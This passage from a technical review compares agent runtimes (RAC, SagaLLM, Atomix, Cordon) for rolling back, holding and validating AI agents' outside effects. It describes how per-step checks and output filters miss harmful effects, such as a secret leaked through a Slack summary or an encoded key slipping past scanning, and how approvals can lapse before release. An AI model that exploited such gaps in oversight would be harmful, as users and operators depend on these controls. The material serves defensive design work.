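RAC matched or slightly beat SagaLLM's success rate in the airline and retail tasks and took less time, but it used only 4% fewer tokens in the airline tasks and 7% fewer in the retail tasks. Adding recovery instructions to the plain agent barely improved its success rate, which reached 82% in the airline tasks and 91% in the retail tasks.

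RAC completed 99% of the telecom tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2% and handed nearly all the others to a person. RAC was slower and used 76% more tokens, but the extra tokens would probably be worth paying for if a company wants its customers' phones fixed.

The second benchmark, REALM-Bench, covers planning and scheduling, and most of the claimed savings come from it. Perera and colleagues used five of its problems and wrote three more whose prompts don't mention the failures in advance. The last two columns divide SagaLLM's cost by RAC's, so a figure above 1 favours RAC.

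| Task | Plain agent solved | SagaLLM solved | RAC solved | Token ratio | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding travel | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 25 | 43 |
| Thanksgiving dinner | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 26 | 39 |
| Wedding travel with a traffic accident | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Thanksgiving dinner with a late flight | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Factory jobs | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5.6 | 15 |
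| Factory jobs, machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 7.9 | 30 |
| Factory jobs, machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Three flights, the last booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The range of 1.5 to 8 summarizes these figures only loosely. RAC was always faster than SagaLLM here, sometimes by much more than 8 times. Its token savings varied from very large to none, and on the flight task it used twice as many tokens as SagaLLM.

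The plain agent solved all five original problems every time, often with fewer tokens than RAC. On the wedding problem with the accident, it used 6,000 tokens and RAC used 33,000. So the large ratios in the first rows mostly reflect the overhead of SagaLLM's advance planning. They are weak evidence for RAC's method of recovery, since an agent with no special recovery did just as well.

The three added problems are better evidence, because the plain agent failed all of them. With recovery instructions, it solved the one with temporary failures but neither of the others. Three runs are very few, though, since a system that succeeds half the time will pass all three one time in eight. Perera and colleagues also report RAC's result on the Thanksgiving dinner as three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

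The flight task is the closest to the trip example, since the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. With Gemini, RAC did this in two of three runs. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC and every other system failed all three runs. With GPT-5.4, the agent that had only recovery instructions matched RAC on four of six problems and succeeded in one fewer run on each of the other two. Better models may therefore need RAC less for ordinary failures, but multi-step cancellation remains unreliable with or without it.

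SagaLLM's results also show the danger of compensating too readily. In an extra test of the permanent machine failures, without limits on tokens or planning, it replanned 10 times, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. This wastes computing time in a simulation, but with real bookings each cancellation could have lasting effects, such as a fee or a confusing email.

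The test tools came with compensating tools, so the evaluation hardly tests what RAC does when it can't find one. The evaluation also doesn't show whether the model would find the right compensating tool among hundreds of poorly named tools.

### Restarting without repeating

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint does not undo its outside effects, so the agent may repeat an action that has already taken effect. In tests reported in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this happened in all ten runs where the agent was restored and in none of the ten where it wasn't. A runtime therefore needs its own record of what the agent has done, and a rule for handling calls whose outcome is unknown.

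*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that saves a durable record of each call to an outside service before making it. If the runtime crashes and can establish that the call never started, it cancels the record. If the call may have started, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the call. It can then look for a receipt that shows the outcome if the service supports this, but otherwise a person may have to find out.

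RAC takes more risk by counting a timeout as a failure and retrying the call if it classifies the failure as temporary. RAC's published steps don't include an idempotency key, so if the airline's reply to a successful booking got lost, the retry could buy a second seat. The rollback may also miss the first seat, because the log lists that call as failed and the rollback is meant to work from completed calls.

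Agent libOS's rule seems better for payments and bookings, even though it leaves some tasks waiting for a person. RAC's retry is fine for lookups such as checking the weather, because repeating them does no harm.

### Who authorises a compensation

A compensation is itself an action, so it needs permission. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a policy that allows an action under some condition also implicitly allows its compensation if that condition later stops holding. Zhang, by contrast, would treat each compensation in Agent libOS as a new operation with its own authority and audit record, although the system cannot run compensations yet.

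Implied permission is faster. Suppose the car booking fails at 3 a.m. and the hotel's free cancellation period ends at 4. If the agent has to wait for someone to wake up and approve the cancellation, the traveller pays for a room she won't use. A saga also can't guarantee anything if a reviewer can refuse its compensations halfway through.

But the compensation is sometimes more dangerous than the action it undoes. Undoing a refund may require a new charge, and a shop that lets its agent refund $120 probably doesn't mean to let it charge $120 to customers' cards. Undoing the creation of a database means deleting it, and the shop may have moved live orders into it since someone gave the permission.

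The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the five-plane architecture also requires the original authorisation to state the compensation explicitly. It sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit approval for the last group. A reviewer could therefore see in advance what the rollback would do. That isn't possible if a language model chooses the compensation only after the failure, as RAC's did in most of the tests. The implied permission would then cover a tool that nobody had considered for that purpose.

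Under Agent libOS's general rules, every operation must have a right to the particular resource, stay within any limits on the task, and satisfy a policy or a human reviewer. A right to book a flight wouldn't include a right to cancel one. This would protect the orders database, but Zhang hasn't built the feature, so nobody knows how often the approval would come too late.

A sensible compromise is to approve the action and its compensation together, with limits on both. The traveller could allow the agent to book a flight for up to $400 and to cancel it within 24 hours for a fee of up to $50. The agent could then cancel while the traveller was asleep, but if the fee had risen to $200, it would have to ask first.

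## Atomix: releasing effects once earlier work has finished

Suppose a customer writes to the shop twice about the same order, first to cancel it and then to change the delivery address, and a different support agent handles each message. Both agents read the order, plan for a few seconds, and then carry out their instructions, which leaves the shop with a cancelled order that has a new delivery address. Locking the record during each tool call wouldn't prevent this, because the conflict arises between the read and the write, when neither agent is making a call.

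An agent that tries several plans in parallel causes a similar problem, because branch contexts can discard the losing branches' files but can't recall emails those branches have sent.

Mohammadi and colleagues released Atomix in February 2026 to handle both cases, and a revised paper followed in May or later. Atomix finalizes an effect only when no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive.

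### Epochs and frontiers

Atomix groups tool calls into transactions. A transaction is the smallest piece of an agent's work whose effects must commit or abort together, typically one round of reading, planning and writing. Each transaction has an epoch, a number that fixes its place in the order of work. Each resource, such as an order record or a file, has a frontier, a number that can only rise. When a resource's frontier reaches $e$, every transaction before epoch $e$ that touches the resource has committed or aborted.

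A transaction $T$ at epoch $e$ can commit only when

$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ reads or changes.}$$

A transaction never waits for itself under this rule, because the frontier can reach $e$ as soon as everything before $e$ has finished.

The rule needs a complete list of the resources, so the orchestrator "seals" each transaction once all its calls have returned. Sealing closes the list. If a tool then reports another read or effect, Atomix aborts the transaction.

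The orchestrator also advances the frontiers, since agents don't have information about the work other agents have left. When an agent makes its calls one by one, the orchestrator can advance after each call. With parallel branches, it has to wait until it has chosen a winning branch and all the others have finished aborting. Systems that process continuous streams of data use markers similar to frontiers to decide when all the records for a period have arrived.

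### Two agents at epochs 5 and 6

Suppose agent A is cancelling the order at epoch 5 and agent B is changing the address at epoch 6. All earlier work on the order has finished, so the order's frontier is 5.

| What happens | Order's frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the order | 5 | Neither is ready to commit |
| B finishes first | 5 | B waits, because 5 is less than 6 |
| A finishes | 5 | A commits and the order is cancelled |
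| The orchestrator advances the frontier | 6 | B may now commit, if what it read is still current |

B's information is out of date because A has changed the order since B read it. Atomix keeps a version number for each resource and increases it with every committed write. It records the number when a transaction first reads the resource and checks it against the current number before the commit. The numbers differ here, so Atomix aborts B and retries it at a new epoch. On the second attempt, B reads that the order is cancelled and can tell the customer. If A had aborted, the order would be unchanged and B could commit.

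Suppose the agents work on different orders. Nothing before epoch 6 touches B's order, so the orchestrator can advance that order's frontier to 6 immediately. B can then commit while A is still planning. But if both transactions also change the same stock record, that record's frontier must reach 6 too before B can commit, so B has to wait for A.

### What an abort does

Atomix treats an effect according to whether it can wait and whether it is reversible:

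| Effect | During the run | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait, such as a write to a local file | Atomix stages it and returns an acknowledgement | Atomix carries it out | Atomix discards it |
| Compensable, such as a hotel reservation | The tool acts at once and returns its real result | Atomix accepts it as final | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds it and tells the agent it is queued | Atomix releases it | Atomix discards it |

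In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If one reservation fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order of dependency, much as a saga would. Providers and other customers can see the reservations until Atomix cancels them, so the frontier controls only when Atomix treats them as settled.

The table doesn't cover irreversible actions whose results the agent needs immediately. If the agent sends an instant bank transfer and its next step requires the bank's confirmation, Atomix can only return a "queued" message. The developer would have to split the task in two or let the transfer go through unprotected.

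A transaction with two irreversible effects, such as two emails, can also stop halfway. Atomix releases them one at a time, and if the first email goes out but the second keeps failing, it can't recall the first. It then records a "partial commit" and lists the effects that were released. Atomix also reports any compensation that failed. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensations fail, these reports were correct in all 600 trials. With the reporting switched off, 36 transactions that had left effects behind appeared clean.

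### Recovery from failed calls

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix by making tool calls fail at random. The main test used 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1. Smaller tests used 10 website tasks from WebArena and seven desktop tasks from OSWorld. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unrepaired effects. With a 30% chance of a fault on each call, the success rates were:

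| | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 57.2% | 37.0% |
| Snapshot rollback | 53% | 53.2% | 37.1% |
| Atomix without frontiers | 3% | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| No transactions | 0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Snapshot rollback, which restores the workflow's saved state and replays the calls, did about as well as Atomix. On τ-bench, they differed by one task. In a larger comparison with 114 runs and a 10% fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 58.8% and snapshot rollback in 53.5%. Both differences could be due to chance.

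The low scores without frontiers are surprising. These tasks ran mostly in sequence, so there was seldom any earlier work to wait for, and removing the frontiers should have made little difference. A synthetic test in the appendix suggests that most of the gap comes from retrying failed calls. It includes a version that has retries but no frontiers:

| Fault, at a 30% rate | Atomix | Retries without frontiers | No transactions |
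|---|---|---|---|
| The call fails before acting | 96% | 94% | 20% |
| The tool acts, but the reply is lost | 98% | 98% | 14% |
| A compensation fails | 96% | 96% | 17% |
| The request arrives twice | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| The call times out | 96% | 96% | 16% |

Retries alone were enough for every fault except duplicate requests, which needed idempotency keys. A simple calculation shows how much retries can help. If a task needs 10 calls and each has a 30% chance of failing, all 10 succeed first time in only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, of runs. If the runtime can retry each call three times, a call fails for good only when all four attempts fail, which has a probability of $0.3^4 = 0.0081$. All 10 calls then succeed in about 92% of runs.

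The synthetic test doesn't perfectly predict results on the real tasks, though. Sagas scored between 94% and 98% on the same four faults in the synthetic test, but only 7% on τ-bench. Duplicate requests also did much less harm on τ-bench. When they were the only fault, at a 10% rate, agents without transactions completed 73% of tasks and agents with Atomix 67%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few tasks.

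### Unwanted emails

Atomix has a clearer advantage over snapshot rollback when a task includes an irreversible action. In the email test, the agent tried to send a message in a transaction that then had to abort. There were 100 trials for each of five causes of the abort: a failed tool, a losing branch, an out-of-date read, a rejection just before the commit, and a timeout.

| Approach | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
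|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Snapshot rollback | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every approach delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't avoid unwanted emails by blocking everything. Snapshot rollback sent unwanted emails after tool failures and timeouts because replaying the workflow sent the message again. The sagas had usually sent the email before the abort.

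Try-confirm-cancel, in which each tool first prepares an action and later confirms or cancels it, also sent no unwanted emails. Neither it nor the lock-based approach uses Atomix's frontiers. Holding the email back protects the customer, and the frontier only helps decide when to release it.

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix takes less work to set up because each tool needs about 17 lines of code, compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for locks with a log. They also count 500 lines of shared code for Atomix, compared with 115 and 168 for the others, respectively. For the prototype's 20 tools, Atomix therefore needs 840 lines in total, which is fewer than try-confirm-cancel (1,115) but more than locks with a log (768). The shop wouldn't have to write the shared code, so Atomix may still be less work.

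Another test ran between two and 16 branches at once and kept one. None of the approaches tested left stray files or database rows from the losing branches. Atomix also sent no emails from those branches, but approaches that didn't hold emails back sent one from each, which meant 15 unwanted messages in a run with 16 branches.

### Agents competing for the same order

For the contention test, Mohammadi and colleagues had four simulated agents cancel and modify the same retail orders, each pausing to plan between the read and the write. They ran the test 100 times and also measured how long the agents waited when they worked on different orders.

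| Approach | Conflicting changes per run | Wait, same order | Wait, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Check for changes and reject outdated writes | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock for each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| No transactions | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

The results were similar when a real model, GPT-4o-mini, did the planning. Eight agents made seven conflicting changes per run without protection and none with Atomix.

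When Atomix ran without its check for out-of-date reads, the conflicts returned, at 4.87 per run. With the check in place and a single frontier for all the resources, there were no conflicts, but agents waited 113 milliseconds. So in this test the check contributed much to keeping the orders consistent, and separate frontiers kept unrelated work from queueing. The queueing gets worse with more agents. With 64 agents on separate orders and a single frontier, each task waited an average of 2.4 seconds.

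Atomix's zero waiting time under contention counts only the time agents spend blocked. It excludes the work an agent has to repeat when its read has gone out of date, which with a real model means paying for another call. In a further test that combined competing agents, faults and confirmation messages, with GPT-4o-mini doing the planning, Atomix's waiting time was 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for a lock on the whole workflow.

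Atomix also didn't clearly beat the best alternatives on safety. In the synthetic version of the combined test, with a 30% fault rate, 65% of its runs finished without any error, compared with 62% or 63% for three other approaches.

### What Atomix relies on

The prototype runs as a single process on one machine. To run its agents on several servers, the shop would need a shared store of frontiers and a replicated log of effects. Mohammadi and colleagues have only sketched how this might work.

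Atomix also handles crashes only partly. In small tests with an SQLite database, the researchers killed the process at four points. No effect happened twice, but all 100 effects whose process died before they ran were lost. With an outside mail provider, a crash between sending an email and recording it can still cause a duplicate, as with an ordinary outbox.

Every tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code that lists the resources a call touches, classifies its effect, and supplies an idempotency key and any compensation. Atomix believes whatever the adapter reports. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced mistakes on purpose and ran 200 trials of each:

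| Mistake in the adapter | Result |
|---|---|
| Lists too many resources | No errors, but more waiting |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives the wrong class of effect | 17 irreversible effects escaped |
| Omits a compensation | 35 irreversible effects escaped, with an alert |

Some of these mistakes are easy to make. A file can have two paths, for example, and an adapter that compares only the text of the paths will treat it as two files. In a test of 28 overlapping resources, text comparison missed 12. A developer who isn't sure what a tool touches should err on the side of listing too many resources.

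The orchestrator can make mistakes too. When researchers had it advance a frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order. When they stopped it from advancing at all, all 200 waited. A single hung agent can also cause waiting. If A stops responding at epoch 5, B and every later transaction on the same order must wait until the orchestrator gives up on A. A short time limit will sometimes abort an agent that is only slow, while a long one delays the transactions behind it.

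The evidence for Atomix's main idea also comes mostly from artificial workloads. The realistic tasks involved little competition between agents, and the researchers tested competition in a simple scenario built for the purpose. They wrote their own versions of the rival approaches instead of testing complete products.

### Safe timing and a right decision

A frontier of 6 means only that earlier work on the order has finished, so the cancellation may still be unwanted. Likewise, if the support agent refunds the wrong customer and no other agent is working on her account, the frontier rule allows the refund immediately.

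Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Atomix doesn't judge what an effect means. When they submitted 22 invalid actions, Atomix committed them all. Developers can add a check that runs just before the commit, and with a suitable check Atomix committed none of them. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), which proposes checking data, evidence, policy and authority together, describes this pre-commit step as a natural place to attach such rules, provided the adapters record everything the rules need.

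An outside test shows that the two questions are distinct. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) used unmodified Atomix to publish approved changes, but altered the approval before the release. It ran each case through both of Atomix's release routes.

| What happened to the approval | With resource checks only | With approval checks added |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed valid | Published | Published |
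| It expired | Published without authority | Refused |
| Its owner revoked it before the first check | Published without authority | Refused |
| Its owner revoked it after the first check | Published without authority | Refused at the final write |
| It lapsed, but another approval covered the change | Published | Published |

All ten releases in the middle column satisfied Atomix's rules about earlier work, but six were unauthorised. In the fourth case, checking shortly before the commit wasn't enough, because the approval was still valid then. Santos-Grueiro caught the problem by checking again inside the database transaction that made the change. An ordinary mail provider doesn't offer a way to do that, so the shop can shorten the gap between the last check and an email's release but can't close it.

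Atomix can also stop safe effects, because its version check reacts to any committed change, even one unrelated to the agent's decision. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using similar version checks in a PostgreSQL database rather than Atomix itself. Those checks blocked 80% of 1,600 actions that were still safe. A check of the conditions that mattered, such as whether a file had passed validation, blocked none of them, but it missed all five hazards for which nobody had written a condition.

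In Atomix, an unnecessary block leads to an abort and a retry, which does little harm if the agent has only staged an email. But if a colleague's note on the customer's record triggers the block after the agent has booked a hotel, the abort cancels the booking and the shop may owe a fee.

The shop could ask a person at the final check whether the refund is right. But while the person decides, the frontiers of everything the transaction touches can't move past that transaction, so a slow review delays every later change to the customer's order, as database locks would.

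## Cordon: reviewing a whole task before anything leaves

Atomix determines when it is safe to release an effect, but developers have to add their own checks of whether the effect should happen at all. Cordon, a runtime that appeared in June 2026, concentrates on those checks. It holds back everything an agent tries to send until the task is ready to finish, then checks the whole task at once.

### A leak in four acceptable steps

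Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, which contain an API key (a password for programs). It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the on-call team's chat channel in Slack. A reviewer would have good reason to approve each step. But if the key is in the summary, sending the message exposes it to everyone in the channel.

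The last step uses a permitted tool and sends to a permitted recipient, as with the invoice rows sent to the auditor. A filter that scans outgoing text might detect the key, but not if an earlier command has encoded it.

Chen and colleagues state the problem in terms of histories. Let $H$ be everything that happened in a task and $\pi(H)$ the part that a particular check can examine. If one history leaks a key, another is harmless, and

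$$\pi(H_{\text{leak}}) = \pi(H_{\text{safe}}),$$

then the check has to treat them alike. It either lets the leak through or blocks the harmless message, however good its rules are. The only remedy is to let the check examine more of the history.

Ordinary mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes several agents removing an outdated feature from Django, a web framework. One agent deletes an attribute that another agent's debugging code still reads. Both finish their own parts successfully, and the conflict appears only when the combined code fails its tests.

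### Prepare, validate, commit

Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction, which can span many model replies and retries. A new task, or a change in what the agent has authority to do, starts a new transaction. Each one has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Cordon intercepts every tool call just before it would run. File changes go to a private copy, which the agent can read back as it works. Messages and other outside actions go to an outbox, where each entry records the destination, the content, what the content came from, any authorisation, and an idempotency key.
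2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the changed files, the outbox and the history behind them together.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real folder and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards both.

The condition for a commit is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \wedge \text{staged}(E) \wedge \text{recoverable}(W, D),$$

where $T$ is the transaction, $E$ its outside effects, and $W$ and $D$ its file writes and deletions. The constraints $C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)$ are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time $t$. So the task has to be valid under the rules in force now, none of its outside effects may have left already, and Cordon must still be able to restore the files.

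The time matters because users may change their minds during a task. If the user writes "don't post anything yet" while the agent is reading logs, the Slack message no longer matches what the user wants, although it did when the task began.

Validity depends on nine rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorised destination, and untrusted input can't justify a change to sensitive files unless the current constraints allow it. A person's approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time, so approving a Slack message doesn't authorise emailing the same text to a customer. Software applies the rules, and a person decides only where policy requires approval.

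All of this depends on complete mediation, meaning that every outside effect has to pass through Cordon. Cordon blocks tools whose effects it can't describe, or records them as violations. It runs commands without network access by default, and a command that needs the network goes through a proxy with a list of allowed hosts. That traffic is recorded, but it seems to leave during the run instead of waiting in the outbox, so the list should be short.

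Cordon also needs a description of what each tool reads, changes and sends. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools offered by servers in the official Model Context Protocol registry. One publisher supplied 45% of them, and 47.2% of the rest carried none of the protocol's four hints about a tool's behavior. Whoever installs Cordon will therefore have to write many of the descriptions by hand.

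### Recording what came from what

To detect the leak, Cordon keeps a derivation record. Each file the agent reads, each command's output and each draft gets an entry, and an arrow connects it to whatever the agent later makes from it. In the outage example, the record contains the path

$$\text{log} \rightarrow \text{summary} \rightarrow \text{Slack message}.$$

Cordon marks the log as containing a secret and passes that mark along the arrows to the message. The message is therefore suspect even if the key no longer appears in it recognisably.

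The hard part is tracing data through the language model. If a model reads a log, a manual and a customer's complaint and then writes three sentences, the runtime can't observe which of those sources it used. Mraz and colleagues suggest a cautious approximation, treating the output as derived from everything the agent has observed through its tools and instructions. This should miss few real connections, but once the agent has opened the log, even "We are investigating" counts as derived from the key.

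Chen and colleagues don't report how often Cordon's record contains a false connection or misses a real one. For a team whose agents read logs all day, these error rates may matter more than any other figure. Too many false connections would bring back constant approval requests, which people learn to accept without reading.

Cordon aborts a whole transaction, but Mraz and colleagues also want to use derivation records to undo only what depended on a faulty step. If the summary of the logs was wrong, the runtime would discard the note and the Slack message but keep an unrelated repair to a settings file. They present this as a research goal and have not built it.

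### Recovering from a crash

Cordon promotes the files and releases the outside effects separately because it controls only the files. After a crash, it can finish copying them or restore the old ones. Once Slack has accepted a message, Cordon can't take it back, and after a crash Cordon may be unable to determine whether Slack accepted the message.

Trofimov and Novikov argue that no runtime can avoid this on its own, because releasing all the effects or none would require the outside services to take part in something like two-phase commit.

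Before it commits, Cordon writes a manifest that lists the file changes, the deletions and the waiting effects. What it does after a crash depends on how far the transaction had got:

| When the crash happened | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that anything ran | Aborts |
| Partway through running commands | Asks for manual review, because it can't tell how far they got |
| During validation | Validates again |
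| Ready to commit, and the files match the manifest | Finishes promoting the files |
| Ready to commit, but the files don't match | Rolls back |
| Already committed or aborted | Leaves the files alone and deals with any unfinished effects in the outbox |

Messages that were waiting or cancelled stay that way. If Cordon had already started to send a message, it sends it again only with evidence that the first attempt failed, which is much the same rule as Agent libOS uses. For an outage alert, though, most teams would probably rather get the message twice than not at all.

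Because Cordon promotes the agent's work and sends its messages in separate steps, a failure can leave a task only partly completed. Suppose the agent's note ends with "The on-call team has been told." If Cordon promotes the note and then crashes while sending the Slack message, the note may be false, and somebody has to check whether the message was sent.

### The 45 harmful workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each lead to a harmful effect, combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of harm. For comparison, they wrote a small program, called an adapter, to imitate each defence.

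| | Stopped before commit | Noticed afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters for existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The same researchers built Cordon, the workflows and the adapters, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They also tested each workflow against only one kind of defence. A company would normally combine several, such as a sandbox, an output filter and approval prompts, which together should stop more than 14.

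The five harms are writes to sensitive files, similar writes hidden inside a command, messages that reveal a secret, commands that upload something derived from a secret, and mass deletions. Each harm has nine workflows, so only 18 of the 45 involve leaking a secret. In one of the other 27, a routine-looking helper command adds a line to the settings for SSH, a remote login program. Cordon ran the command on the private copy, found the change and blocked it. In another, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes more files than the policy allows. Cordon can catch this by counting the staged deletions, without a derivation record.

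Chen and colleagues didn't test Cordon with individual parts switched off, so it is unclear how much the derivation record contributed beyond the private copy and the outbox.

Because every workflow was harmful, a runtime that blocked everything would also have scored 45. Two ordinary benchmarks check whether Cordon blocks legitimate work too. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, it completed every task with and without Cordon. So Cordon doesn't seem to interfere with normal work. But neither benchmark was designed to test cases where an agent has good reason to read a secret and then to send an unrelated message.

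### Faster or slower

Cordon made the 45 workflows 24.6% to 27.9% faster if one leaves out the time spent waiting for approval. With that time included, the result depends on the reviewer's decisions:

| | Average time | Compared with the plain agent | Model calls, all workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.55 seconds | | 162 |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.35 seconds | 22.7% slower | 119 |
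| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.64 seconds | 7.5% faster | 125 |
| Cordon, some of each | 31.12 seconds | 21.8% slower | 127 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to Cordon cutting off harmful runs before the agent reaches their later steps. On this account, Cordon saved by doing less work rather than by doing the same work faster, and a harmless task would have nothing to cut off. The explanation fits the rejections better than the approvals, yet the runs with every request approved used the fewest model calls.

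Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of the measured time, which again excludes the waiting. For harmless tasks, that share is probably a better guide to Cordon's overhead than the speedup is.

The two results for approved requests imply that each task waited about 12 or 13 seconds for approval. A person reading a whole task will usually need longer. If a review takes five minutes, it accounts for nearly all of the delay, so a difference of a few seconds in the runtime hardly matters.

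### Rollback compared with Git

For the rollback test, Chen and colleagues scripted five failures, such as a bad edit across several files, and ran 15 trials. After each rollback, they checked whether the task could resume.

| Method | Rollback alone | Whole recovery | Leftover differences | Tasks that could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
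| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first three numerical columns give medians. Git's restore and reset commands ignore files that Git doesn't track, so they didn't remove the ones the agent left behind. Adding the clean command removed those files, and the combination failed only where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

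Cordon does its bookkeeping before the rollback, so the rollback itself is quick but the whole recovery takes longer than with Git. Neither delay is long enough to bother anyone. For files alone, Git's reset and clean commands did nearly as well as Cordon, but clean also deletes untracked files that the user had before the agent started. A private copy avoids this because the agent never touches the originals.

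### When the agent needs the real answer

Suppose the outage agent also opens a support ticket with the hosting company, quotes the ticket number in its Slack message, and asks the company to restart a server. The agent only has to copy the ticket number into the message, but it needs the result of the restart to decide what to do next. Neither exists while the requests are in the outbox. Chen and colleagues don't explain what Cordon returns to the agent in such a case. Choosing what to return is probably the hardest design problem for any runtime that holds effects until the end.

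Local commands don't raise the problem because, unlike a restart at another company, they can run in the private copy and produce real output. *Shall We Approve?* also withholds that output from the agent until its approver accepts the command. If the approver blocks the command, the agent gets the reason instead.

#### Simulated replies

A language model could make up the hosting company's reply. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this. The models received a tool's source code, the complete starting data and the call, and had to predict both the reply and the resulting data. For calls that changed something, they got the resulting data exactly right in 10% to 23% of cases. With reasoning switched on, the range was 19% to 25%.

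Exact matching is strict, since some results include a timestamp that nobody could predict. But the models also had source code and data to work from, which the outage agent wouldn't have because the hosting company won't share its own. Some errors were basic. In one call, the data listed a task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly treated it as complete and rejected a request to complete it.

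When a call changed three or more values and the predicted data was wrong, four of the models still produced exactly the right reply text in 50% to 64% of cases, so the agent would get no warning of the error. If a simulated reply reported a successful restart, the agent would draft "The service is back", and the reviewer would be approving a message about a restart that had not happened.

Simulation is more useful as a rehearsal. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a model try out a plan on simulated tools, then gives the successful plan to an agent that uses the real ones. This raised GPT-4o's score on a benchmark of tool use from 76.9% to 84.6%. The model that judged the rehearsals accepted one in eight failed attempts, so a plan still needs review after a successful rehearsal. The agent also still needs the real tools' replies when it carries out the plan.

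Other systems use predictions to save time. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent continue from a predicted reply while the real call is running, and keeps the continuation only if the prediction matches the real reply exactly. It also starts likely calls early in isolated copies. Together, these two methods cut average task time by 11.8% to 32.5%. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes a looser test, which accepts a prediction that means roughly the same thing as the real reply.

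These systems normally get the real reply soon after the prediction, but with an outbox it comes only after someone releases the call. A runtime could release the restart first and keep everything based on the prediction in the outbox until the real reply confirms it, much as Speculator does with its guesses. If the prediction was wrong, the agent would have to redo the later steps, and somebody would have to review them again.

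#### Placeholders

The ticket number is easier. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a format in which an agent writes several calls at once and uses "$1" in a later call to stand for the result of the first. An outbox could do the same by staging the Slack message with a placeholder for the ticket number. The runtime would then open the ticket, fill in the number and send the message.

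A placeholder works only if the agent doesn't need to know the value. For example, the agent can copy a placeholder for a ticket number, but it needs the actual result of a restart to decide whether to call an engineer.

The reviewer also approves a message with a blank that will be filled in later. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) requires the released call to be exactly the one the reviewer approved, and filling in the blank would violate that. A reasonable compromise is to limit what can go into the blank, for example to eight digits, so that an outside service can't put arbitrary text into an approved message.

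#### Asking without committing

Sometimes the agent can get a real answer without causing the effect. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 trip budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. If it had asked for two quotes first, it would have found the problem before paying anything.

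A quote can go out of date, so a hold with an expiry time is safer. Mraz and colleagues want outside services to make changes tentative by default, so that they take effect only after confirmation. They leave open how long a service should keep a tentative change for an agent that may work for hours. Few services have a reason to offer tentative changes yet, so the agent can't count on them.

#### Splitting the task

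The outage agent could finish everything that doesn't depend on the restart, submit the restart for review, and wait. Once the restart is released, the agent would read the real reply and begin a second transaction.

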